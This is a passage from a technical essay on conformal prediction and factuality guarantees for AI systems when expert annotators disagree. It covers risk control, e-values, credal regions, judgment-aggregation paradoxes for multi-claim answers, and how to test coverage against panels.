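Neither repair is necessary, because a different argument proves the 1 − α guarantee for the original method. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended conformal prediction from errors that either happen or don't to losses that can take values in between. Its theorem applies to any bounded loss that never increases as the prediction set grows, such as the share of a tumour's pixels that an outline misses.

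The uncovered share of a label distribution meets these conditions. It is 0.4 for the set {A} in the three-to-two example, it never exceeds 1, and it can only shrink as the set grows. Write Lᵢ(t) for the uncovered share in calibration case i at threshold t. The method chooses the lowest t for which

(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 19 cases and α = 0.1, the uncovered shares may add up to at most 1. Suppose that at some threshold the prediction sets miss the minority label in three cases where the panel split three to two, and miss nothing else. Each miss adds 0.4, for a total of 1.2, so the threshold has to rise. If the labels were set by majority vote, none of these three cases would count as a miss.

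To see why the rule works, suppose we also knew the new patient's uncovered share. We could then choose the lowest threshold at which the average share over all 20 patients is at most 0.1. The new patient is equally likely to be any of the 20, so their expected uncovered share would also be at most 0.1. Since we don't know the new share, we use its worst possible value, the 1 in the numerator. This can only raise the threshold, which can only reduce the uncovered share. The expected uncovered share is the probability that the set misses a randomly chosen expert's label, so aggregated coverage is at least 90%.

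The same argument applies to Monte Carlo conformal prediction if each label distribution is replaced with the shares among the ten labels drawn for that patient. A total uncovered share of at most 1 then means that at most 10 of the 190 drawn labels may score above the threshold, so the threshold is the 180th smallest score, as before. The guarantee is therefore 1 − α for every m, and the weaker 1 − 2α came from the original proof, not the method. If the company has the full label distributions, it can skip the random draws and use those distributions directly.

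Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, proved an equivalent result for data in groups, such as children in classrooms. Their method gives every group the same total weight, divided equally among its members. If each case is a group, each expert's label is a member, and every case has the same number of labels, their threshold is identical to the Monte Carlo one. They also proved that coverage is at most 1 − α + 2/(n + 1) when no two cases share a score. With 1,000 cases and a 90% target, coverage is between 90% and about 90.2%. With 19 cases, the upper limit is 100%. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, warn that the method can be overcautious with few groups.

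Before this result, researchers with several observations per group had to choose between an efficient method and one with proven coverage. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) recommended pooling the observations if approximate coverage was acceptable, and repeatedly drawing smaller samples if the user needed a guarantee.

Lee and colleagues' method allows different numbers of labels per case, but it assumes that the order of the labels within a case carries no information. A company can easily break this assumption by asking more experts only when the first ones disagree. Suppose 70% of a profession would choose A, and the company asks two experts, then three more only if those two disagree. When the first two agree, they usually choose A, and the company stops asking. On average, A then gets about 75% of a case's labels,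 so the calibration set understates the minority view. To avoid this, the company can calibrate on the first two labels alone, or choose which cases get more experts without looking at the votes.

### E-values

*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) avoids the problem with averaging by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1. The paper's e-value is the new case's score divided by the average of all n + 1 scores, including the new one. If the cases are exchangeable, the new score is as likely as any other to be above the average, and the expected ratio is 1.

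A quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of 1 can be 10 or more at most 10% of the time, because otherwise its expected value would exceed 1. For α = 0.1, the method therefore lists every diagnosis with an e-value below 10. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however strongly they depend on one another, so the method guarantees coverage of 1 − α with m labels drawn per case and needs no correction.

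The disadvantage is that the method is very cautious and usually stays far below this 10% limit. Suppose the score is one minus the model's probability, and the average score is 0.2. No score can exceed 1, so no e-value can exceed 5, and the method lists every diagnosis for every patient. Gauthier and colleagues instead use the negative logarithm of the probability, which has no upper limit. Even then, if the average score is 0.5 and the calibration set is large, the method excludes only diagnoses to which the model gives a probability below about 0.7%.

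Gauthier and colleagues tested both methods on 857 small photographs for which at least two labels each had 10% or more of the annotators' votes. With a 70% coverage target, the Monte Carlo method covered about 70% of labels, while the e-value method covered about 90% with larger sets. They left open the problem of why the Monte Carlo method performs well despite its weaker guarantee. The proofs from risk control and grouped data solve this problem and remove the main reason to use e-values here.

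E-values remain useful for other purposes. A doctor who has time to consider only five diagnoses can use them to fix the list at five and let the error rate vary from patient to patient, whereas ordinary conformal prediction requires fixing the error rate in advance. The e-value guarantee then limits the ratio of actual to stated error on average.

### Credal regions

A prediction set lists labels but doesn't show how experts divide among them. A doctor who reads "accept or reject" for the blood-thinner answer can't tell whether one specialist in ten would reject it or half would. A credal region gives this information as a set of label distributions. In *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024), the region contains the panel's actual distribution with probability at least 1 − α.

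The method scores each whole distribution by averaging the label scores, weighted by the share of experts who chose each label. Suppose the model gives "correct" a probability of 0.7 and "incorrect" 0.3, so the labels score 0.3 and 0.7 respectively. If a share q of experts accept the answer, the distribution's score is 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q), or 0.7 − 0.4q. The threshold is calculated from the calibration panels' distributions in the usual way. If the threshold is 0.5, the region contains every distribution with q of at least 0.5. The user could then read that between half and all of the panel would accept the answer.

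This interval applies to a panel like those in the calibration set, not to the whole profession. A five-person panel can produce only six values of q, and the region doesn't account for the chance that another five specialists would have voted differently. *probly* (2026) checks whether credal regions contain the distribution of annotators' votes, and it also doesn't account for the annotators' own uncertainty.

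A more serious problem with this score is that its regions can suggest that experts might be divided but can never establish that they are. The score is a weighted average, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the lowest-scoring label, which is the model's top-ranked label. Any non-empty region therefore includes the possibility that the experts unanimously choose that label.

In two skin cases that Caprio and colleagues present, the region included a unanimous verdict of "medium risk", and they concluded that all the uncertainty came from a lack of knowledge that more data might supply. But this score would have led them to the same conclusion about every case, including one on which dermatologists will always disagree. They mention that other researchers have tried different scores.

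To turn a credal region into a set of labels, Caprio and colleagues take the smallest set with probability at least 1 − δ under every distribution in the region. This set contains a randomly chosen expert's label with probability at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), or about 90% if α and δ are both 0.05. For the blood-thinner answer, {correct} might have a probability of only 0.5 under some distribution in the region, so the set has to include both labels.

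Caprio and colleagues tested this on photographs, artificial data and the dermatology data, with the 419 conditions reduced to low, medium and high risk. The regions contained the experts' distributions about as often as intended, and the resulting lists exceeded their coverage targets. The lists were usually smaller than those from an earlier way of converting regions into labels. The calculation checks every subset of labels, which is easy for three labels but impossible for 419, which have more than 10¹²⁶ subsets.

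Stutz and colleagues considered calibrating on whole distributions but thought the results would be difficult to interpret and use. A list of labels is more practical when there are hundreds of possible diagnoses, but an interval such as "50% to 100% of specialists" seems easy enough to understand when a claim has only two possible labels.

### Why noisy labels can seem harmless

These results are compatible with the finding that random label errors usually make conformal prediction more cautious, because the two studies calibrated on different kinds of labels. Einbinder and colleagues used single annotators' labels and covered the majority label more often than their target required. Stutz and colleagues used voted labels and covered too few individual opinions.

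The two findings are consistent, because voted coverage was higher than aggregated coverage in both. A single annotator's label is one draw from the label distribution, so Einbinder and colleagues were effectively using Monte Carlo conformal prediction with m = 1. Their method targeted 90% aggregated coverage, while Stutz and colleagues' baseline targeted 73% voted coverage.

The earlier example with 80% unanimous cases shows the same relationship. If the prediction sets contain only the majority's label or a label nobody chose, and are equally accurate on clear and contested cases, aggregated coverage is always 0.92 times voted coverage:

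| Calibrated to 90% of | Voted coverage | Aggregated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Voted labels | 90% | 83% |
| One random expert's labels | 98% | 90% |

Voted coverage can be lower than aggregated coverage if a system often gives only the minority's answer, since the set {B} scores 0 for voted coverage and 0.4 for aggregated coverage. This could happen if an AI model has learned the same misconception as a minority of the experts.

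The gap matters when the minority labels may be right, but not when they are mistakes, although the mathematics is the same in both cases. An annotator who calls a car a cat has made a mistake, and ignoring that label loses nothing. But if two of five dermatologists suspect melanoma, they may be right, and a list without melanoma could harm the patient.

### Whether agreement with experts is worth guaranteeing

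The main objection to aggregated coverage is that experts can agree with one another and still be wrong, as they were about stomach ulcers.

Stutz and colleagues accept that their guarantee concerns experts' judgements. They argue that no method can guarantee coverage of the true label distribution, because nobody in their setting ever observes a label from it. They call coverage of what experts would say about the new case "the best one can hope for". They add that their method makes no more assumptions than calibrating on voted labels does. A voted label also summarises expert opinion, but it treats the winning label as certain and discards the rest.

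This is a good reply if the alternative is voted labels. Voting would have done no better on ulcers, and where experts are divided, it requires more assumptions and gives the user less information. But the reply is weak when biopsy results are available to check the experts against.

The reply also doesn't show that the label distribution approximates the probability of each diagnosis. Stutz and colleagues demonstrate their method on artificial data from three overlapping groups, whose true labels are known. With a 95% target, calibrating on the most probable label covered far fewer than 95% of the true labels, while Monte Carlo calibration reached the target. But they used the true probability of each label as the label distribution. They acknowledge that experts' votes approach the true probabilities only if the experts' labels follow the true distribution.

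Experts tend to give the label they think is most likely, even when they are unsure. Suppose 100 dermatologists all believe that a lesion has a 70% chance of being a harmless mole and a 30% chance of being melanoma. If each can give only one label, all 100 will probably write "mole". A list of possible diagnoses that omits melanoma would then have perfect aggregated coverage, even though every dermatologist thinks the list has a 30% chance of being wrong.

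Rankings help, because all 100 experts would put melanoma second, and inverse rank normalisation would give it a share of one third. But the ranking and the share would be the same if the experts thought the chance of melanoma was only 5%. A company that wants its calibration set to reflect the experts' doubts should ask them for probabilities and average those. The average would still depend on how well the experts judge probabilities.

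For a claim like "the benefit outweighs the risk of bleeding", there may be no true distribution for the experts to approximate, so the objection is much weaker. The spread of opinion is then the most informative thing a company can calibrate to, provided the company describes the guarantee accurately. "90% correct" would be misleading, because the mathematics proves only that "at least 90% of the time, the list includes the answer that a specialist chosen at random from our pool would give".

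## Choosing whose approval counts for an answer with several claims

Aggregated coverage suits a diagnosis because each specialist names one condition, and the prediction set either contains it or doesn't. But a written answer makes several claims, and specialists may object to different ones. A company that wants to say "experts approve 90% of our answers" has to decide which experts must approve which claims.

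Suppose the system writes four claims about the elderly patient with the irregular heartbeat, and five heart specialists, A to E, judge each one. The scores and verdicts are invented:

| Claim | Score | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. This kind of irregular heartbeat raises the risk of stroke | 0.95 | Nobody |
| 2. Blood thinners lower that risk | 0.90 | Nobody |
| 3. The standard dose suits this patient's kidneys | 0.80 | C |
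| 4. For this patient, the benefit outweighs the danger of bleeding | 0.60 | D and E |

Each claim has majority approval, but only A and B accept the whole answer, because C, D and E each reject at least one claim. The answer passes if the company counts votes on each claim separately, but not if it counts votes on the answer as a whole.

### Five standards for the same answer

The filter deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold, so raising the threshold removes claim 4 first and then claim 3. Each specialist's personal threshold is the lowest one at which they accept every remaining claim. It is 0 for A and B, 0.60 for D and E, and 0.80 for C.

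From smallest to largest, the five personal thresholds are 0, 0, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.80. A majority accepts the filtered answer once the threshold reaches the third smallest, 0.60, and all five accept it at 0.80. Counting votes claim by claim instead sets the threshold at the score of the highest-scoring claim that a majority rejects. There is no such claim here, so the threshold is 0.

| Standard | What the company guarantees with 90% probability | Labels for each calibration answer | Threshold for this answer | Claims kept |
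|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim majority | A majority accepts each remaining claim, though not always the same majority | Several experts per claim, who can differ between claims | 0 | 4 |
| Answer majority | A majority accepts the whole filtered answer | Several experts, each judging every claim | 0.60 | 3 |
| Random expert | An expert drawn at random accepts the whole filtered answer | At least one expert, judging every claim | 0, 0.60 or 0.80, depending on the expert | 4, 3 or 2 |
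| Share q | At least a share q of the panel accepts the whole filtered answer | Enough experts to measure q, each judging every claim | 0 for q up to 0.4, 0.60 for q up to 0.8, 0.80 above that | 4, 3 or 2 |
| Everyone | The whole panel accepts the whole filtered answer | Several experts, each judging every claim | 0.80 | 2 |

To apply the last four standards, the company needs to know who rejected which claims. If different people label different claims, the company sees only that 20% reject claim 3 and 40% reject claim 4. Approval of the whole answer could be anywhere from 40%, if no one rejects both claims, to 60%, if everyone who rejects claim 3 also rejects claim 4.

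Experts took about six minutes to judge each fact for *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), which tested AI summaries of medical research. At that pace, five specialists would need a combined two hours for a four-claim answer, and 2,000 hours for a calibration set of 1,000 such answers. Using one specialist per answer, which is enough for the random-expert standard, would reduce the total to 400 hours.

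In pilot work for *DeepFact* (2026), a paper on fact-checking long AI research reports, experts concentrated well on the first several claims and then judged less and less reliably. Second annotators who knew the field slightly less well also tended to defer to the first annotators, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Shorter sessions would help experts concentrate, and hiding the first annotators' verdicts would help reduce deference.

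### The discursive dilemma

Courts with several judges have the same problem, which Kornhauser and Sager (1993) called the doctrinal paradox in *The One and the Many*. In the usual example, repeated in *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004), a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds both, another finds only the contract, and the third finds only the breach. Two of the three judges accept each condition, but only one would hold the defendant liable. According to *Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* (2010), such votes have occurred many times in the US Supreme Court.

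In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, the philosophers List and Pettit (2002) showed that this problem, now usually called the discursive dilemma, extends well beyond courts. In one of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They would do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so two of the three accept each condition, yet all three oppose the purchase. Similarly, each claim in an AI answer could have majority support among experts even though no expert accepts the whole answer.

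List and Pettit also proved that the fault extends beyond majority voting. They considered voting rules that accept any combination of individually consistent views, give all members equal weight, and decide every proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone. No such rule can always produce group views that are complete, consistent and include everything they imply. Groups get around this by giving up one of the requirements on the rule. They can talk until their views converge, let one person decide, or give some propositions priority and derive the rest from them.

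A company needs only one verdict per answer, so the theorem doesn't prevent it from issuing a guarantee. The danger is that the company will calibrate the guarantee to votes on individual claims but advertise it as covering approval of whole answers.

How often a majority of experts accepts every claim but not the whole answer depends on the number of claims and on who objects. If each of five experts independently rejected 10% of claims, this would happen in about 19% of four-claim answers and 68% of ten-claim answers. Real experts' objections overlap, so the true figures should be lower. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) provide data from gallbladder surgery in *When accuracy hides risk*. Three experts judged whether each video met three safety criteria before the surgeon applied the first clip. In 192 videos, exactly one expert thought that all the criteria were met, but in 18 of those videos (9%)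 a majority still judged each criterion to be met.

The dilemma disappears if experts differ only in strictness. Suppose D, rather than C, had rejected claim 3. The specialists would then run from most lenient to strictest in the order A, B, C, E, D, and whenever one rejected a claim, every stricter one would reject it too. C, in the middle, would side with the majority on every claim and on the whole answer, which would pass by three to two. List and Pettit describe a more general version of this condition.

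So a company has reason to find out why its experts disagree before it settles for claim majorities. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts checking claims reached an alpha of only 0.39, but most of their disagreement came from how strictly they applied the standard. Claim majorities may be fairly safe there, but they look riskier for health answers like those in HealthBench, where differences in physicians' strictness explained very little of the disagreement.

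Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation By Quota Rules*, studied rules that accept a proposition only if enough members of a group do. Using such a rule to require more than a majority for each claim helps less than one might expect, because small minorities add up. If 19% of a profession rejects each of four claims, and no one rejects more than one, every claim has 81% support but only 24% of the profession accepts the whole answer. To guarantee that a majority accepts a ten-claim answer, the rule must allow fewer than 5% to reject each claim, so on a five-person panel nobody may reject any. List (2006) explains in *When to defer to supermajority testimony* that only unanimity on each claim ensures that the group's approval carries over to what the claims jointly imply.

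Kornhauser and Sager think neither way of counting is always better. They recommend that judges openly discuss which one to use and vote on it, considering whether the outcome or the reasons matter more, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences are. By those tests, a separate majority on each claim suits a list of side effects that a reader looks up one at a time. The blood-thinner answer needs approval as a whole, because a doctor who acts on it relies on the dose and the recommendation together.

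### Calibrating to a randomly chosen expert

No published claim filter seems to calibrate to several experts' separate verdicts on each claim. Researchers who collect several verdicts usually merge them. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how AI models respond to people in crisis, takes the majority verdict of three raters on each criterion, although the raters were unanimous on only 75% of criteria. *VeriTrail* (2025), a method for tracing unsupported claims, uses an author's label where the annotators have no majority. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) spent about $7.50 per claim on human checking and reduced the results to one label. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o labels the claims. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) applies conformal prediction to differences between annotators, but in content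 moderation.

The following method is therefore derived from conformal risk control and still needs testing on real answers. For calibration answer i, let Lᵢ(t) be the share of experts who reject at least one claim remaining at threshold t. For the four-claim answer, this loss is 0.6 below a threshold of 0.60, because C, D and E each reject at least one remaining claim. It is 0.2 from 0.60 up to 0.80, where only C does, and 0 at 0.80 and above.

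This loss meets the conditions for conformal risk control, because deleting a claim can't make an expert reject an answer they had accepted. If every expert accepts an empty answer, the loss also reaches 0 at a high enough threshold. The company can therefore choose t by the same rule as for label distributions, replacing the uncovered share with Lᵢ(t).

If the calibration answers and the new answer, together with their panels, are exchangeable, a randomly chosen expert accepts the whole filtered answer with probability at least 1 − α. With one expert per answer, the loss is 0 or 1, and the rule reduces to ordinary split conformal prediction on that expert's personal threshold.

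The standards can now be compared on a whole calibration set. With 19 answers and α = 0.1, the losses may add up to at most 1. Suppose some of the answers are copies of the four-claim example, and every expert accepts everything in the others:

| Answers like the example | Claim majority | Answer majority | Random expert | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
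| 6 or more | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With six such answers, C's objections alone add up to 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, which is over the limit, so the random-expert threshold rises to 0.80. Under the answer majority, a lone objector never counts, no matter how many answers have one.

The random-expert standard also has the advantage that its meaning doesn't depend on the size of the panel. "Everyone approves" is a much stronger statement about ten experts than about three, but the average share of experts who object estimates the same quantity for either panel. The standard also implies weaker versions of the others. If a randomly chosen expert rejects at most 10% of answers, a majority of the panel must accept at least 80% of them, because at least half the experts reject each answer that fails to win a majority.

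Its main weakness is that it counts slips as objections. Suppose specialists who agree about everything each reject a true claim by mistake 2% of the time. For a four-claim answer, the chance of a false rejection under each standard is:

| Standard | Chance that slips alone cause a rejection |
|---|---|
| Claim majority | 0.03% |
| Answer majority | 0.4% |
| Random expert | 8% |
| Everyone | 33% |

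Slips alone would use up most of the 10% allowance under the random-expert standard and would exceed three times the allowance under unanimity. Rechecking the labels therefore matters most under these two standards. Unanimity also lets the strictest expert set the threshold. Xiang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a smaller set of surgical videos, where in 18 of the 20 disputed cases the same annotator had approved a video that the other two rejected.

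### What the standards cost

In the example, unanimity removes two claims and the answer majority removes one. Both would remove more if the disputed claims had high scores. If claims 1 and 4 exchanged scores, so that the claim about benefit and bleeding had 0.95, unanimity would delete the entire answer. The answer majority would set the threshold at 0.80 and keep claims 4 and 2, which A, B and C accept. It would keep the most disputed claim and delete the undisputed one about the risk of stroke.

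Filters can delete most of the supported claims even when experts don't disagree. Rahali, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Verification*, scored claims by how far several language models supported them, and calibrated on whole answers with one label per claim. On biographies, the filtered answers met all six factuality targets, but the filter kept only 1.7% to 9.8% of the supported claims and left 30% to 75% of the answers empty. On medical questions with a 90% target, it kept 37% of the supported claims. If a company replaced those labels with a panel's and required unanimity, it would have to delete more claims wherever a panelist objected to one that the single label had supported.

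With a more lenient threshold, the 10% of errors a system is allowed can all fall on contested answers. Xiang and colleagues found errors concentrated this way in a surgical system that analyzes video and either confirms that the safety criteria are met or asks the surgeon to check again. They first set the threshold so that the system would wrongly confirm about 10% of the videos that failed by majority vote. On the test videos, the overall rate of wrong confirmations was 10.5%, but it was 21% (8 of 39) among failed videos that one expert had approved in full.

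A better model won't necessarily solve this, because if it makes fewer errors on clear cases, it can make more on disputed ones and stay within the same overall limit. In the researchers' example, 27% of the failed videos are disputed. If the overall error rate stays at 10% and the rate on clear videos falls from 6% to 3%, the rate on disputed videos rises from 21% to 29%. Their evidence that this happens with real models is less certain. In the final test, the less accurate of their two models wrongly confirmed 12 disputed videos, compared with 8 for the more accurate one.

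Their remedy is to limit the error rate among disputed cases separately, with 90% confidence. This requires identifying which calibration cases divided the experts, but the system doesn't have to recognise a disputed case in use. Wrong confirmations among the disputed test videos fell from 8 to 2, but the system confirmed only 10% of the adequate videos in time, down from 35%.

The same limit could apply to text. The company could take the calibration answers that a majority rejects in full but at least one expert accepts, such as the four-claim example, and require that a majority rejects at most 10% of them after filtering. By Xiang and colleagues' formula, it needs at least 22 such answers to establish this with 90% confidence, and with exactly 22, none can fail.

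### Changing the text

Deleting claim 4 leaves the doctor with facts about strokes and doses but no help with the decision. The system could instead rewrite the claim to report the disagreement ("specialists disagree about whether the benefit outweighs the danger of bleeding"), attribute the view ("most guidelines recommend a blood thinner here") or say something less specific ("a blood thinner is a reasonable option"). If D and E accept the new sentence and nobody else objects to it, four of the five specialists accept the whole answer, the same number as after deletion, and the answer still covers all four topics.

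Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) developed the last of these in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*. Their system samples 100 replies to a question from a small language model and groups them by meaning. Starting from the most common reply, it adds similar ones until the group covers a chosen share of the 100, and then GPT-4o writes a claim broad enough to fit the whole group. Calibration sets the size of that share. In one example, the question was where the performer Pepi Litman was born. The first answer, Kyiv, was wrong. The next version, a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, was also wrong, but "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was right.

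Jiang and colleagues found that the small model became more accurate than GPT-4o on a set of hard factual questions by being vaguer, and that its answers became steadily less informative. For another set, which several people had answered, they counted a reply as correct if it was consistent with any one person's answer. On a panel of five, that would be the share standard with q = 0.2, under which the four-claim answer passes unchanged.

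Vagueness works well when the possible answers are close to one another, such as two cities in the same country, but less well when experts give opposite advice. Any sentence that covers both "take the drug" and "don't take the drug" recommends nothing. "A blood thinner is a reasonable option" is a useful compromise, but only if D and E think their colleagues' choice is defensible.

Rewriting also complicates the mathematics. Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises with the threshold, and a rewritten claim meets that condition if everyone who accepted the original also accepts the replacement. Anyone who thinks the patient should take the drug will presumably agree that it is a reasonable option, but A may think the question is settled and reject "specialists disagree". Jiang and colleagues had a similar problem because GPT-4o's broader claims were not always implied by the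 narrower ones. They used learn-then-test, which runs a statistical test on each possible setting and works even if the loss sometimes rises with the threshold. The experts also have to judge the rewritten sentences, because their verdicts on the originals don't carry over.

### Whether opinion is easier to guarantee than fact

"Most heart specialists would prescribe a blood thinner here" is true or false regardless of who is right about the prescription. A well-run survey could settle it, and D and E could accept it without changing their minds about the prescription. Attributing a contested judgement to the people who hold it can therefore turn it into a factual claim with one right answer.

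A statement like "Eight in ten specialists would prescribe it" is also clearer than most hedges. Jiang and colleagues point out that "likely" has no exact meaning, and that "an 80% chance" may only describe how sure the model is. A doctor could also take that 80% for the patient's chance of benefiting.

But somebody has to know what specialists think about a question that no panel has seen. A language model may have read guidelines and surveys on common problems, but there may be none that cover an elderly patient with one short episode. For the calibration questions, a five-person panel is too small to show what specialists as a whole think. Asking the panelists whether most of their colleagues would agree produces guesses, which also need checking.

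A filter's confidence scores don't distinguish disputed claims from false ones, because both can score low. If the system rewrote every low-scoring claim as a disagreement, it would falsely tell users that specialists disagree about whether aspirin protects against stroke as effectively as a blood thinner, and so present an error as a view that some specialists hold.

Written guidelines are a better reference than guesses about colleagues. One careful reader can check the claim "The 2023 guideline of this association recommends the drug for patients with these features." A claim about "most guidelines" is harder to check, because the company must decide which guidelines to count and whether old ones still qualify. Even with a fixed set of documents, experts may disagree about whether the evidence supports a claim. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts each checked the same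 five medical claims against the same research abstracts, and their agreement stayed low after several rounds of changes to the task. In 20 of the 25 verdicts, the expert found no relevant abstract. The paper argues for explaining the evidence to people instead of giving them a verdict.

Attribution can also make a guarantee too easy to meet. "Some doctors recommend this" is true of almost any treatment, so a system could reach 90% by putting "some doctors" in front of every doubtful claim. To prevent this, a company can require each attributed claim to name its source or state how widely experts hold the view. It can also report how many of its answers rely on attribution.

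A true report of expert opinion may still mislead someone who acts on it. In 1980, the statement "most specialists believe that stress and acid cause stomach ulcers" was correct. It was also easier to guarantee than a claim about what causes ulcers, but a patient needed to know the cause.

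## Checking the guarantee without an undisputed answer key

A company usually tests a factuality guarantee by running the system on labelled answers that it kept out of calibration and counting how often the labels support the result. But the test labels normally come from the same panel as the calibration labels, so any mistake the panel shares is in both. A panel of stomach specialists in 1980 would have made the same mistake about ulcers in both sets, and a filter calibrated on their labels could still have scored 90% on the test.

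The company can therefore use measured coverage to check whether its threshold works on new answers by the panel's standard. To find errors that the whole panel shares, it needs other evidence, which the AI model may not provide because models and experts can fail on the same cases. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examines images of skin lesions that both image classifiers and dermatologists consistently misclassified. The dermatologists' agreement with the labels had a kappa of 0.61 on ordinary images and 0.08 on these. Their agreement with each other also fell, from 0.46 to 0.28, which would have warned a company of a problem. In the ulcer example the specialists agreed, so the company would have had no warning.

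### How much of the figure is chance

Measured coverage can miss 90% by luck alone. With 50 calibration cases and a 90% target, long-run coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, according to the beta distribution that Walls and colleagues also use. The test set adds variation of its own:

| Calibration cases | Test cases | Standard deviation of measured coverage |
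|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 5.9 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 4.2 points |
| 1,000 | 50 | 4.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

With 50 cases of each kind, a result of 84% is only about one standard deviation low, so it is little evidence of a problem, and a result of 96% is little evidence that the system is better than promised.

A buyer mostly cares about the one threshold the company uses. A large test set measures that threshold's coverage directly, however few calibration cases there were. If the labels support 450 of 500 test answers, the long-run coverage is probably between 87% and 92%. Researchers often split their data in half many times and average the results instead. This shows whether the method works on average, but the average can look perfect even if this company's own calibration set was unlucky.

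Monte Carlo conformal prediction also draws labels at random during calibration, and Stutz and colleagues point out that its coverage is an average over those draws too. A company should therefore fix the draws and the target level before it looks at any test results, so that it can't keep redrawing until the test comes out well.

### Contested cases on their own

A system with 90% coverage overall may have 98% coverage on the 80% of cases that experts agree on and 58% on the rest (0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 58 = 90). Experts disagree about blood thinners for some elderly patients, and a doctor asking about one of these cases needs to know the 58% figure, so the company should report the two figures separately. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend the same for medical benchmarks because a single score can't distinguish a capable model from one whose answers happen to match those of one group of physicians.

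For text, the company should use the experts' verdicts on the unfiltered answer to decide which cases are contested. If it used their verdicts on the filtered answer, approval from a panel of five could never exceed 80% in a contested case, because at least one member would have objected. The company would also get no credit when the filter removed the disputed claim.

Whether 58% is a bad result depends on what was possible. When five experts split three to two, a system that names only one diagnosis can cover at most 60% of their labels. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the reference answers are uncertain enough, a real expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. In the three-to-two example, a new expert who votes the way the panel does would match a randomly chosen member 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. So it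 helps to publish an independent expert's score on the same contested cases. But a system that can list several diagnoses could have listed both and covered all five experts, so a low figure may mean that it gave one answer where it should have given two.

Contested cases also need their own test set. A random sample of 200 cases would contain only about 40 of them. If the system covers the label in 23 of those 40, its true coverage on contested cases could be anywhere from 42% to 72%. To narrow that range to 7 points either side, the company needs about 190 contested cases. It can collect extra ones, provided it weights them by their normal share of all cases when it calculates overall coverage.

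### Changing the panel

The most direct way to test how much a guarantee depends on its panel is to have a second panel of experts judge the same test answers. If the two panels disagree on 10% of the answers, a system with 90% coverage by the first panel's verdicts could have anywhere from 80% to 100% by the second's. The range widens as labels become less reliable. Borgohain and Mariathas cite *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021) for the result that when only 70% of labels are reproducible, an AI system's measured agreement with them can range from 40% to 100%.

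A company that can't afford a second panel can leave out one member at a time, score that member against the others, and compare the result with the AI system's score. This works only if the company has kept each person's labels separate, for example by storing one row for each person and case. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), researchers wanted to compare AI models with each of three dermatologists in this way. Of the 716 public cases they started with, 318 had photographs that all three dermatologists considered good enough to grade. The researchers then had to reconstruct which diagnoses belonged to which dermatologist, which left them with 78 usable cases. Those 78 were harder than the 240 they had to drop, with more diagnoses per case and less confident dermatologists.

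Adding raters shows how much the labels might have varied by chance. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, estimated this without recruiting more raters. They replaced each case's label distribution with many slightly different ones that the same kind of experts could plausibly have produced, and scored the AI model against all of them. A number called the reliability controls how much these distributions vary. In one version of the method, it works roughly like the number of experts whose labels formed the original distribution.

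For the blood-thinner answer, the panel's shares are 0.6 for "correct" and 0.4 against. With a reliability of 5, "correct" is the most popular label in 69% of the simulated distributions. With a reliability of 50, it is the most popular in 92%. Using the voted label treats this figure as 100%, as if the reliability were infinite. To apply the method to coverage, a company can simulate a new distribution for every test case, recalculate coverage, repeat both steps perhaps 1,000 times and report the range.

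Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues tested four image classifiers on dermatology data with 419 possible conditions. In one case, six dermatologists were divided mainly between hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma. Two of the classifiers included hemangioma in their top three, so both were right if hemangioma counts as the correct answer. But one of them left out melanoma, and its top three contained the most plausible condition in only 70% of simulations, or 52% with a different method of combining the dermatologists' rankings. The other classifier listed both conditions and scored at least 99% with both methods.

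At least a quarter of the cases had substantial uncertainty of this kind. Accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable simulations, and scoring against a single fixed label usually made the classifiers look better than they were. The ranking of the four classifiers also changed when they had to find the two or three most plausible conditions instead of one. A buyer choosing between two products based on a 2-point difference could easily have picked the wrong one.

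Nobody knows the right reliability for a panel, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of values. Their model also assumes that dermatologists err independently, so with enough annotators it assigns nearly all the probability to one label, even if they are all wrong. It therefore measures how much the answer key depends on which experts were available, but it can't detect a mistake that they would all make.

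#### Whose views the system misses

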